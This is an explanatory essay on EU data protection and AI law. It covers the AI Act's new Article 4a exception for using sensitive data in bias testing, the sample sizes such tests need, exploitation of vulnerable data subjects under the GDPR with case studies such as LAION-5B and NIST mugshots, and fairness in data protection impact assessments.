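Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for finding and correcting bias. It covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit scoring. Providers are those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service.

The EU has since replaced it. Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which covers many more organisations:

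- Providers of high-risk systems, as before.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, meaning those who use them, such as an employer with a recruitment tool.
- Providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

The last two groups may use sensitive data only to look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. All three groups must meet the six conditions set by the old article.

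| Condition | What it means for a bias test |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Consider the substitutes first |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | Store group labels apart from names |
| Strict, documented access controls | Name the people who may see the data |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Check who can open the files in cloud storage |
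| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Keep the summary tables and delete the records |
| Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary | Record which substitutes were considered and why they failed |

Although the regulation dates from July 2026, Article 4a is in a chapter of the AI Act that applies from 2 February 2025. Providers of high-risk AI will not have to check their datasets for bias until December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, providers should be able to test lawfully while they prepare. A company that used ethnicity data in 2025 might argue that Article 4a covers it retrospectively, but it would have to show that it met all six conditions at the time.

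The words "strictly necessary" appear in both parts of the new article. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked legislators in January 2026 to keep that standard, according to the National Law Review. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024), van Bekkum explains, based on the Court's case law, that the standard requires the provider to define precisely which bias it is looking for and choose the least intrusive method that works. A general aim of making the model fairer would not be enough, but testing whether it rejects qualified applicants with a disability more often than others might be.

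Article 4a does not provide a legal basis under Article 6, because it applies in addition to the GDPR. Van Bekkum thought providers could rely on their legal obligation to examine datasets for bias. Most of those covered can no longer do this, because Article 4a creates no obligation for the two new groups and the high-risk duty does not yet apply. Companies will probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which gives people a right to object.

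### Does Article 4a help a university?

It helps researchers less than its wording suggests, because the AI Act excludes some research. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps two exclusions. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

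Read literally, the second exclusion would stop a company from relying on Article 4a to test a product before its release, which is when testing is most useful. The legislators cannot have intended this, since they backdated the article so that providers could prepare. The exclusion for pure research is harder to avoid. A university that builds an experimental model and never releases it is not a provider. The AI Act's duties do not apply to it, and the Act's permissions probably do not either. It should rely on consent or a national research law.

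Researchers who audit a system already in use have a better argument, especially if they work for the hospital or authority that uses it. But the ban on access by other parties makes it hard for an outside team to get the data. Because the data must be deleted, nobody can later repeat the analysis on the same records, although under the EDPB's draft, research results should be verifiable. A team can publish its code and summary tables so others can check the method, but not the data.

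### The argument over the exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave two arguments for an exception. It would let organisations find out whether their systems discriminate by accident, and it would have symbolic value. The first argument is much stronger. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues could not have exposed the bias in American hospital software without records of patients' race.

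Early critics said the exception was too narrow. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that only providers of high-risk systems could use it, and *It's complicated* (2025) noted that the final Act kept this limit. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze could, and must, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the Act's high-risk list, so van Bekkum concluded that Breeze had a duty to remove the bias but no exception allowing it to use sensitive data to do so. Article 4a now gives companies like Breeze a way to test for bias.

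The opposite fear is that companies will use bias testing as a pretext to collect sensitive data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that letting AI providers interpret the rules invites deliberate misuse at the expense of data protection. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) explains that reusing the data for another purpose would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. But outsiders can rarely see how a company uses its data. Article 4a does not require an authority to approve the collection, and the written reasons for it stay with the company unless a regulator asks for them.

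Extending the exception to all AI systems makes this worry more serious, because many more companies can now claim it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm that can result when an organisation holds such data. A requirement to notify the supervisory authority before collecting the data would have been a simple safeguard. Without it, much depends on whether regulators ask to see the records.

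### How many people a test needs

A team can calculate in advance how much sensitive data a bias test requires. Suppose it wants to compare the share of ill people that a screening model misses in two groups. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of ill people (cases) needed in each group is approximately:

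n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 cases per group.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Cases per group | People per group if 10% are ill | People per group if 1% are ill |
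|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 6,800 | 68,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 38,000 | 380,000 |

With two groups of equal size, the first test involves 4,000 people and the second 13,600. Halving the gap more than triples the number of people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". People usually cite it to argue against collecting more data, but "adequate" also rules out collecting too little. If a hospital asks 300 patients about their ethnic origin and only 30 of them are ill, it takes a risk with their data and will probably have too few cases to learn anything about bias. Van Bekkum recommends using a power analysis to find the smallest sufficient sample.

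Only ill people affect the miss rate, so a hospital with 10,000 patients and 1,000 cases needs to know the ethnic origin of only those 1,000, unless it also wants to compare false alarms. The team can also use fewer cases from a small minority by using more from the majority. With four times as many cases from the majority, about 145 from the minority are enough to detect the larger gap, though the total rises from 400 to about 725.

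Deciding which gap matters is harder than calculating how many records are needed to find it. A gap between one in five cancers missed in one group and one in ten in another clearly justifies asking 1,000 patients about their origin. Using 76,000 people's records to find a gap of two percentage points might be justified for a national screening programme, but hardly for a prototype that the hospital may abandon.

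### Can a team manage without the data?

The first condition of Article 4a requires organisations to consider substitutes for sensitive data. There is little evidence on how well these work. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Fair AI* describes privacy-preserving methods for bias analysis as understudied.

Researchers who lack data on a sensitive characteristic most often infer it. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated American taxpayers' race from their names and addresses, and checked the method against records where people had stated their race. They concluded that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The method relied on official statistics about surnames and race, which some European countries, such as France, do not collect.

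Errors in inferring people's groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the software is right about 95% of the people it puts in group A and 70% of those it puts in group B. If the true miss rates are 10% and 20%, and the software's errors are unrelated to who is missed, the team will measure 10.5% and 17%. It would then need about 440 cases per group to detect the difference, instead of 200. Inference therefore requires more people's data, and it doesn't avoid the legal problem, because the inferred labels are special category data too.

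A trusted third party works better where one exists. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency for student finance used an algorithm to select students for fraud checks. It considered their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home, which look harmless. The agency did not record students' ethnic origin, but Statistics Netherlands already lawfully held data on their migration background and gave the auditors only totals. The totals showed that the algorithm affected students with a non-European background more. Van Bekkum points out that published figures by postcode would not have been good enough, because students with grants are not typical of their neighbourhoods.

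*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the same algorithm without demographic data. A program sorted more than 250,000 students into clusters and looked for those that the algorithm treated differently. It pointed to the disparity that the official statistics had already shown. This is encouraging, but the auditors knew what they were looking for, and their simulations showed that the tool can give misleading results. Without the statistics, they would still have had to work out that an unusual cluster was related to ethnic origin. The method is useful for deciding where a test with demographic data is worthwhile.

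Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Employers in Boston have used it to measure pay gaps across more than 100,000 employees without disclosing their payrolls. In 2018, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed that it can also be used to check a model's fairness while the sensitive attributes remain encrypted. Someone must still collect those attributes, and encrypted data about identifiable people are personal data, so the team needs an exception under Article 9. The technique is better seen as a safeguard, which could help a company comply with the ban on access by other parties.

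Synthetic data have a similar limitation. Van Bekkum notes that a provider can generate representative synthetic records only from a representative sample of real ones, so it may need the exception to produce them. Synthetic data can also distort what a bias test is meant to measure. In 2022, Georgi Ganev and colleagues found that generators with strong privacy protection changed the relative sizes of groups, with some narrowing the differences and others widening them. Synthetic patients are useful for checking that the test software runs correctly, but a hospital still needs data on some real patients in a minority group to establish how often a model misses them.

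## What counts as exploiting data subjects?

A team that needs real data on a small minority may be tempted to get it from people who find it hard to refuse. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards. Google wanted its phones' face recognition to work better on darker skin. Former workers said their supervisors had told them to rush people through the questions and walk away from anyone who became suspicious. Google suspended the collection. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) calls it a paradox that attempts to reduce racial bias have involved recruiting homeless people of colour, which made them even more vulnerable.

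The GDPR's articles do not define exploitation. The only direct official statement is in the design elements that the EDPB published in 2020, where it tells controllers not to "exploit the needs or vulnerabilities of data subjects". In another element, it asks them to aim for a balance of power and to counter any imbalance they cannot avoid. The EDPB gave no example of exploitation, but the word "needs" suggests a wide meaning, since a healthy and well-paid person may still need a mortgage or a visa.

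People who complain that a dataset exploits someone may mean any of three things:

- The controller used a person's weakness to get the data, as the contractors in Atlanta apparently did.
- The controller uses the data to prey on a weakness they reveal, for example by offering expensive loans to people whose spending shows that they are short of money.
- The controller keeps the value of the data without giving a fair return, for example by selling a model trained on patients' records to other hospitals while the patients gain nothing.

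The GDPR supports the complaint about how data are obtained most strongly and the complaint about an unfair return least.

### Can someone who agrees and gains be exploited?

Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that taking advantage is not always wrong, since nobody blames a chess player for using a weakness in an opponent's defence. The hard part is explaining what makes it unfair. In the seventeenth century, John Locke used the market price as the test. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town short of food, but would act unjustly if he asked the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally cost £100.

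In *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer asked whether exploiting someone is seriously wrong if both sides agree and both gain. As *'Relief of oppression'* explains, he thought a transaction was exploitative if it divided the benefits unfairly, and he treated any injustice in the person's background as a separate question. He admitted that a standard for fair division is hard to specify.

On this view, Google's contractors would have exploited homeless people by paying them $5 for a scan that would have cost $50 from an office worker. The people's homelessness alone would not make the deal exploitative, because the contractors did not cause it. But if the contractors offered everyone $5, and only people without money accepted, the offer would pass Locke's test. The market price is therefore a poor guide to exploitation where most of the sellers are desperate.

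Most philosophers accept that someone can gain from a transaction and still be exploited. The bioethicist Stephen Wilkinson partly disagrees. According to an essay from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, he counts a transaction as exploitation only if the exchange is unfair and the consent is invalid. Someone who knowingly accepts a bad wage may deserve more money but is not exploited on his definition.

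Wilkinson's definition fits the EDPB's guidelines badly, because they treat free consent as part of lawfulness and exploitation as part of fairness. If exploitation always required invalid consent, listing it separately under fairness would add almost nothing. On the more natural reading, a controller with valid consent can still exploit people, though no court has said so.

The broader view leads to a puzzle. A company that collects no data in a poor town will not be accused of exploitation there, but one that collects data and pays a little faces the accusation even though it leaves people better off. The usual reply is that someone who chooses to deal with people takes on duties towards them. The GDPR works in a similar way, because it binds only those who process personal data. But strict rules may lead researchers to stay away.

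### Who is vulnerable?

Recital 75 of the GDPR mentions vulnerable people but names only children. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines ask controllers that rely on legitimate interest to consider the imbalance of power, especially with under-18s and other vulnerable groups. Guidance on DPIAs that the EDPB has endorsed also counts employees, mentally ill people, asylum seekers, older people, patients and anyone else in an unequal relationship with the controller as vulnerable.

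This last category is the most useful, because it does not depend on what kind of person someone is. In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that circumstances add or remove, rather than as a label for a group. A law student can easily turn down a stranger's survey, but she may agree to join her own examiner's study because she is worried about her marks. The faculty can remove most of that pressure by having someone from another university recruit the participants and keep their names from the examiner. It is harder to keep participation secret in a prison, because staff usually know which prisoners have left their cells to see a researcher.

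Under paragraph 37 of the EDPB's 2026 draft on research, receiving healthcare does not in itself affect someone's capacity to consent, unless an illness severely affects them. This contradicts the common assumption that patients can never consent freely. TMF (2026), a German network for medical research, welcomed the clarification.

Törnqvist (2026), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, objects that the paragraph narrows the idea of vulnerability, because the DPIA guidance lists patients as vulnerable regardless of how ill they are. The two texts address different questions and need not conflict. A hospital can treat its patients as vulnerable when it assesses risks and still accept that most of them are able to give or refuse consent.

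Törnqvist's example of terminally ill patients is harder to answer. Such a patient may understand everything and still have no real choice, because joining the trial is the only way to get the treatment. The draft deals mainly with the patient's capacity and contains little on whether there is an alternative. Törnqvist also asks how a company that sees only coded data could know that a patient is too ill to consent, and whether it may rely on the treating doctor's judgement. It would be sensible for the final text to allow this, since the doctor has met the patient.

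### When consent is not free

Paragraph 36 of the EDPB's draft gives convicted people, pupils, and unemployed or disenfranchised people as examples of those who may be unable to consent freely. It says the controller should not use consent as its legal basis if there is any doubt.

This takes the decision away from the people with the least power, which may seem perverse. If a university relies on the public interest instead, a prisoner can object to the use of his data and give reasons, but he cannot simply withdraw. The draft addresses this by separating the legal basis from the question of whether to ask him. The university can still seek his agreement as an ethical requirement or an extra safeguard, and it must then respect a refusal. But it cannot use a signature he felt unable to withhold as its legal justification.

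The draft's example for pupils is a public agency that monitors the quality of education. By law, the agency can share pupils' grades and gender with researchers, as well as diaries in which teachers and school nurses have noted pupils' behaviour and wellbeing. The pupils are not asked, but schools replace their names with codes, and researchers work in a secure environment from which they cannot download personal data. Researchers also need ethical approval to use health data. In this case, a published law and an independent check protect pupils better than a consent form handed out by the head teacher would.

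Paragraph 38 deals with services that people need. A hospital may ask for a single consent to treatment and clinical research where the two are interrelated, but it may not refuse care to patients who won't let it use their data for unrelated research. On the same reasoning, a job centre could not make benefits depend on whether claimants let it train a model on recorded interviews. The draft contrasts this with a chain of fitness studios that asks new members to share data for sports medicine but lets them join without agreeing and withdraw at any time.

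### Payment that is too much or too little

The EDPB accepts that people may be paid for taking part in research. Under paragraph 39, consent would normally still be freely given if the payment replaces lost earnings, but a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect whether consent is free. The EDPB does not say what percentage of income counts as significant.

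Suppose a speech project pays €150 for five hours of recording. That is 5% of the monthly income of someone who earns €3,000, but 27% for someone who lives on benefits of €560. The fee might therefore undermine the second person's consent but not the first's. If the team cut the second person's fee to 5% of her income, she would receive €28, or €5.60 an hour, while the better-off volunteer earned €30 an hour. The team would have protected her freedom to refuse by underpaying her, which is the kind of unfair division that Wertheimer had in mind.

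Some evidence suggests that the worry about large payments is exaggerated. In 2004 Scott Halpern and colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure about imaginary drug trials that paid up to $2,000. Higher payments made patients more willing to take part but no less sensitive to the risks, and did not sway poorer patients more than others. Because the trials were hypothetical, however, no patient was deciding whether to accept real money to pay an urgent bill.

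In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority took the stricter view and stopped the company behind World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, from paying Brazilians in cryptocurrency. It thought the payment could interfere with free consent, particularly for vulnerable people. Brazilian law resembles the GDPR on this point. The decision makes more sense for an iris scan than for a recorded reading of newspaper sentences, because nobody can change their irises after a leak.

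A research team can avoid much of the problem by paying everyone the same hourly rate. It can pay in full even if a participant later withdraws the recordings, so that nobody has to leave their data in the project to keep the money. It can also limit the number of sessions so that participants do not come to rely on the fee to live. Where doubts remain, paragraph 36 points to another legal basis. *TEDI* (2025) provides indicators for comparing dataset documentation, including statements on whether consent was voluntary and revocable and whether data workers were paid at a benchmarked rate.

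### Using data against the people they describe

Regulators had linked this kind of exploitation to fairness before the EDPB wrote its list. In guidelines on profiling that the EDPB later endorsed, they illustrated the duty of lawful, fair and transparent processing with the example of a data broker that sorted consumers into groups such as "Rural and Barely Making It". The broker sold the profiles to lenders, who offered these people expensive loans. This was unfair because it used what the data revealed about the consumers' finances, even though nobody had tricked them into handing it over.

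Emotions are another such weakness. In *EU law and emotion data*, Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) describe an online platform that infers a user is sad and shows him an advertisement for a video game, and an airline website that charges an anxious customer more. They conclude that using emotion data to manipulate people may breach the fairness principle. They also point out that a controller must tell people that it infers emotions and why, but need not tell them which emotion its software detected.

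According to the same article, an emotion inferred by software is never special category data, and only the input can be, such as a person's heart rate, which is health data. That view is probably too narrow now that the Court of Justice has interpreted health data broadly in *Lindenapotheke*. It would be hard to argue, for example, that software that infers depression from someone's voice falls outside Article 9.

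The inferences are also often wrong. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test in which eight commercial systems for reading facial expressions were right between 48% and 62% of the time. Such low accuracy is a reason to distrust these systems in hiring, but it does not protect people from exploitation. A seller who targets sad people can make money by being right slightly more often than chance, because the mistakes cost the seller little.

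For researchers, the risk of exploitation usually comes from how others use their results. A model that detects problem gambling from bank transactions could help a clinic offer treatment or help a casino find its most profitable customers. Researchers who release such a model should at least use a licence that forbids the casino's use, and they may have good reason to give the model only to clinics.

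### The AI Act's narrower ban

The EU's AI Act separately prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This rule, Article 5(1)(b), has applied since 2 February 2025.

| | GDPR fairness principle, as the EDPB reads it | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any processing of personal data, including collection and training | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system |
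| Whose weakness | Any need or vulnerability of a data subject | Vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | None required | Material distortion, intended or actual |
| Harm | None mentioned | Significant harm to that person or someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Legal force | Binding principle, non-binding interpretation | Binding rule |
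| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

If the Atlanta case had happened in Vienna, the AI Act's ban would not have applied, because the contractors were collecting data and no AI system was distorting anyone's behaviour. The GDPR would have applied, and the complaint would have been about invalid consent and probably unfairness too.

Both rules could apply to a chatbot that detects loneliness in older users and talks them into spending their savings. If it only persuaded them to chat for another hour each evening, significant harm would be hard to prove under the AI Act, but a supervisory authority could still consider the use of their data unfair. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga predicted this difficulty when writing about the 2023 draft, and thought the draft would leave lost time and money unaddressed. The recitals of the adopted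 Act also mention serious harm to financial interests, so lost time is the main remaining gap.

### Taking the value without a fair return

*Benefits and payments for research participants* reports a consensus in research ethics that an unfair distribution of the benefits of research is exploitative. Some ethicists consider avoiding exploitation a researcher's main duty. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* explains their view that, because a study exists to produce knowledge, researchers do not owe participants the best possible care but must not take unfair advantage of them.

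Ethicists have argued for decades about what research participants in poorer countries should receive. The reasonable availability approach requires sponsors to make a treatment available to the community that helped test it. The fair benefits approach allows other returns, such as clinics or training, and the community negotiates its share. According to *Benefit sharing*, this approach is concerned with the amount people receive rather than the kind of benefit, and the return should rise with the risks and burdens.

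The fair benefits approach suits datasets better than reasonable availability, because a dataset often leads to no treatment or product to share. But it is still a bargain, and a community that badly needs a clinic may accept too little. *'Relief of oppression'* therefore proposes that researchers' obligations should go beyond the bargain and respond to the oppression participants live under. It is also unclear who should benefit. *Ethical standards for mental health and psychosocial support research in emergencies* lists participants, communities and entire countries as candidates, and treats the question as unresolved.

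Paying individuals for data scraped from the web makes little sense. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) notes that the people who bear the privacy risks of training differ from those who benefit, and that schemes to pay contributors have not scaled to the datasets used to train large models. A €100 million fund shared equally among the 5.85 billion image links in the LAION-5B dataset would pay less than two cents per image.

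A shared benefit can work better for a defined community. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking people to read sentences aloud. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language, kept control of them and declined to sell them to an outside company. The speakers received a tool they wanted for a language that large companies had neglected.

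The GDPR does not require a fair return to data subjects. It gives them no right to payment or a share of profits, and the EDPB has said that personal data are not a tradeable commodity. The ban on exploiting "needs or vulnerabilities" is also a poor basis for a claim, because a company that trains a model on everyone's holiday photos has not taken advantage of anyone's weakness. Benefits to data subjects count in the balancing test, and the EDPB's draft expects researchers to keep to the ethical standards of their field, which in medicine include fair benefits. For genetic research on isolated populations, the EDPB also wants researchers to tell the community what benefits to expect. These considerations support a fair return only indirectly, so a claim based only on the lack of one would probably fail.

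The fairness principle has even less to do with low pay for people who label data. In 2023 Wired reported that prisoners in Finland were labelling text for a start-up at €1.54 an hour. The GDPR protects any personal data the project holds about those prisoners, but labour and prison law govern their wages.

### Mugshots in tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. In 2018, its main identification test used 26.6 million photos, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. NIST also lets researchers download a smaller set of mugshots of 518 people who have since died.

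In March 2019, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised NIST in Slate for testing software on photographs of people who had never agreed to it, including people under arrest and visa applicants. Someone under arrest cannot refuse a photograph, and many people who are arrested are never convicted. NIST did not take the pictures, but it benefited from these people's inability to refuse.

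The claim that these people's communities received nothing is weaker. In December 2019 NIST published a study that tested 189 algorithms on mugshots and on visa, immigration and border photos. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. This is some of the best evidence that critics of police face recognition have. But the tests, which NIST has continued, also help companies sell more accurate systems to the police, so the people in the photos may reasonably doubt that they gained overall.

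The GDPR does not cover an American agency's use of American police photos. It also does not protect dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules for it. A European university that obtained mugshots of living people would have to comply with the GDPR, including its special restrictions on data about criminal offences. The university would also need a very good explanation of why photos of volunteers would not be enough.

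### YouTube videos of gender transition

Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington built a dataset of more than 1.2 million face images from YouTube videos of 38 transgender people. The videos showed their faces changing during hormone therapy, over periods from a few months to three years. Karl Ricanek, who led the project, wanted face recognition to work despite such changes, and had suggested that someone might take hormones to deceive border controls.

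In 2017 The Verge reported that some of the people in the videos had not known about the dataset. Ricanek said he had shared only links to the videos, for research, and had stopped doing so years earlier. Keyes and Jeanie Austin obtained university records and reported in 2022 that the team had shared the videos as well as the links, and had left copies in an unprotected online folder until April 2021.

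Many of the people had posted the videos to help others going through the same thing. The researchers used the videos to make people easier to recognise after a transition, which can endanger someone who has kept it private. Better software might also spare trans travellers trouble at passport gates. But with only 38 people involved, the team could have asked them whether they wanted that, and it is hard to see why it did not.

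American researchers often justify such collections by citing open licences or fair use, an exception in US copyright law. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) explains that these settle only the copyright question and do not replace the informed consent of the people shown.

The GDPR almost certainly did not cover the collection, because an American university collected the data before the regulation applied. It would cover a European laboratory that kept a copy after May 2018. The laboratory might argue that the people had manifestly made data about their hormone therapy public, which could satisfy Article 9. It would still have to show that its use of the data was fair, which would be very hard given the harm to people who had trusted an audience of their peers.

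### Children's photos in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of children from Brazil in the dataset in June 2024, and 190 of children from Australia in July. Some came from family blogs or videos that few people had watched, and some captions or web addresses gave the child's name.

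Human Rights Watch had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images. The true number of children in it is therefore probably far higher, but nobody can calculate it from these figures because the organisation searched for children rather than sampling at random.

LAION promised to remove the photos but, according to Human Rights Watch, also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet. That position comes close to shifting the controller's risk onto data subjects, who in this case are children. LAION had already withdrawn the whole dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024.

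LAION's dataset is the only one of the three that the GDPR clearly covers. LAION is established in Germany, so the regulation applies to its work wherever the children live, and a Brazilian family can complain to a German authority.

Whether LAION exploited the children is less clear. It collected everything its filters let through and did not seek out children. The EDPB's wording does not mention intention, and one can argue that LAION took advantage of people who did not know what was happening and could not object. Still, a regulator could more easily show that the use was unexpected or the harm unjustified. The exploitation argument is more useful against a controller who chooses people because they are vulnerable, or who learns of their vulnerability and carries on. None of the three cases seems to have led to a regulator's ruling on fairness.

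### Does protecting vulnerable people keep them out of research?

If any study of vulnerable people risks an accusation of exploitation, cautious universities will recruit other participants. Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, ask the EDPB to recognise that leaving data unused means fewer discoveries. They add that asking patients for new consent during acute or traumatic treatment can itself be a burden. The second argument is more persuasive, because the first would justify almost any dataset.

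Leaving people out of research can harm them. In a 2021 study by Google researchers of 432 people with speech impairments, standard speech recognition got a median of 31% of words wrong, compared with 4.6% for models adapted to each person's own recordings. Those models required people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy to record themselves. A rule excluding them for their own protection would have left them with the less accurate standard software.

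Children are a harder case, since they rarely benefit from a study themselves. *Non-beneficial pediatric research* distinguishes two ways of putting a child's interests first. The first allows research only if it is in the child's best interests, while the second also allows research without a direct benefit if it does not expose the child to undue, serious risk. A university that wants to record schoolchildren reading aloud, so that reading software understands young voices, would probably fail the first test and pass the second. The GDPR is closer to the second, because controllers must justify risks but do not have to show that each person benefits.

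The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which the EDPB's draft cites on consent, has a workable rule in its 2024 version. Medical research with people in a situation of particular vulnerability must respond to their health needs, and those people must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the work is impossible with less vulnerable people, or if leaving them out would make existing disparities worse. The speech project easily meets these conditions. The dataset of transition videos does not, because it addressed a border agency's question rather than one trans people had asked.

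The EDPB's example for consent shows how easily relying on consent can exclude people. An institute wants to study how public authorities treat people with a particular neurological disease. On the advice of a patients' organisation, it relies on consent and leaves out those too ill to give it. But the authorities probably treat the most seriously ill patients worst, so the study may overstate how well patients are treated. According to a footnote in the draft, some national laws let relatives or guardians consent for a patient who cannot. Where such a law exists, the institute could seek their consent and still leave out any patient who seemed distressed by the questions.

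## How can a research team show that its project is fair?

A team can include job seekers, patients or other people in a weak position if it can show how it has protected them. It usually does this in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Even where the GDPR does not require a DPIA, a shorter version is useful for almost any project that trains a model on people's data.

### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

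Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. It names three such cases: automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale use of special categories of data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Each supervisory authority also publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA.

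EDPB-endorsed guidelines add nine warning signs, including scoring people, combining datasets and using data about vulnerable people. As a rule of thumb, a controller should carry out a DPIA if at least two of them apply. Training a model on benefit records easily meets this threshold, while a study of 40 adult volunteers reading newspaper sentences aloud usually would not.

The assessment must at least describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before the processing starts. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate DPIA is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

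The EDPB (2026) has drafted a common DPIA template covering the legal basis, data minimisation, retention and data quality. Its use is voluntary, but the Digital Omnibus could make a standard template compulsory, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* (2026). A Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, has separate headings for fairness and for the opinion of data subjects. A team whose form lacks these headings should add them.

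### Where fairness enters the assessment

Article 35 does not mention fairness, but Kasirzadeh and Clifford found three places in it where fairness matters. The first is the idea of high risk, since a controller that skips the DPIA or does it badly would seem to breach the fairness principle too. The second is automated evaluation, which can produce biased results. They cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who thought it odd to call processing fair if the model discriminates by race. The third is the test of necessity and proportionality, which involves weighing people's interests against the controller's.

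If a missing DPIA also counts as unfair processing, it could be expensive for controllers, because the maximum fine for unfairness is twice the maximum for failing to carry out a DPIA. But an authority may hesitate to punish the same omission under both rules. The Irish regulator, for example, refused to fine Facebook separately for unfairness.

### What fairness metrics can and cannot settle

Kasirzadeh and Clifford also asked whether fairness metrics could give a DPIA a concrete test. The literature contains more than twenty definitions of fairness, some of which compare error or selection rates between groups. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so somebody first has to decide what makes two people similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that the result would have been the same if the person had been, for example, of another sex. This is hard to test,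 because a team that changes "woman" to "man" in a job seeker's record but leaves in the eight years she spent at home with her children has not described the man she would have been.

Several of these metrics conflict mathematically, so a controller can choose one that its model passes and call the processing fair. Metrics also deal mainly with bias, and cannot show whether people expected the processing or felt able to refuse it. Kasirzadeh and Clifford still want controllers to consider metrics, and think that a thorough DPIA is often a large part of acting fairly. But they warn that a DPIA depends on the controller's own judgement, and that some companies' business models may be unfair however carefully they complete the assessment.

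A team can reduce the problem by choosing the metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before it sees any results, and recording its reasons. It still has the same freedom to choose, but it can no longer pick the metric that makes its model look best, and reviewers can challenge the choice while it can still be changed.

### What regulators find in practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has seen more AI documentation than most regulators. In September 2026 it announced that it had dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and had assessed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with controllers,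 and generative AI for 79% of that share.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency was an issue in 72% of decisions. Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little, for instance that fraudsters might evade a system they knew about. The DPC answers that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to tell them before processing. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or placed in a feature people do not use.

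These figures come from companies that chose to discuss their products with the regulator, so they are a poor guide to how often university projects go wrong. They are also weak evidence about fairness, because the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on fairness. Talking to the regulator does not amount to clearance either, since the Commission says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company has not dealt satisfactorily with the risks to people.

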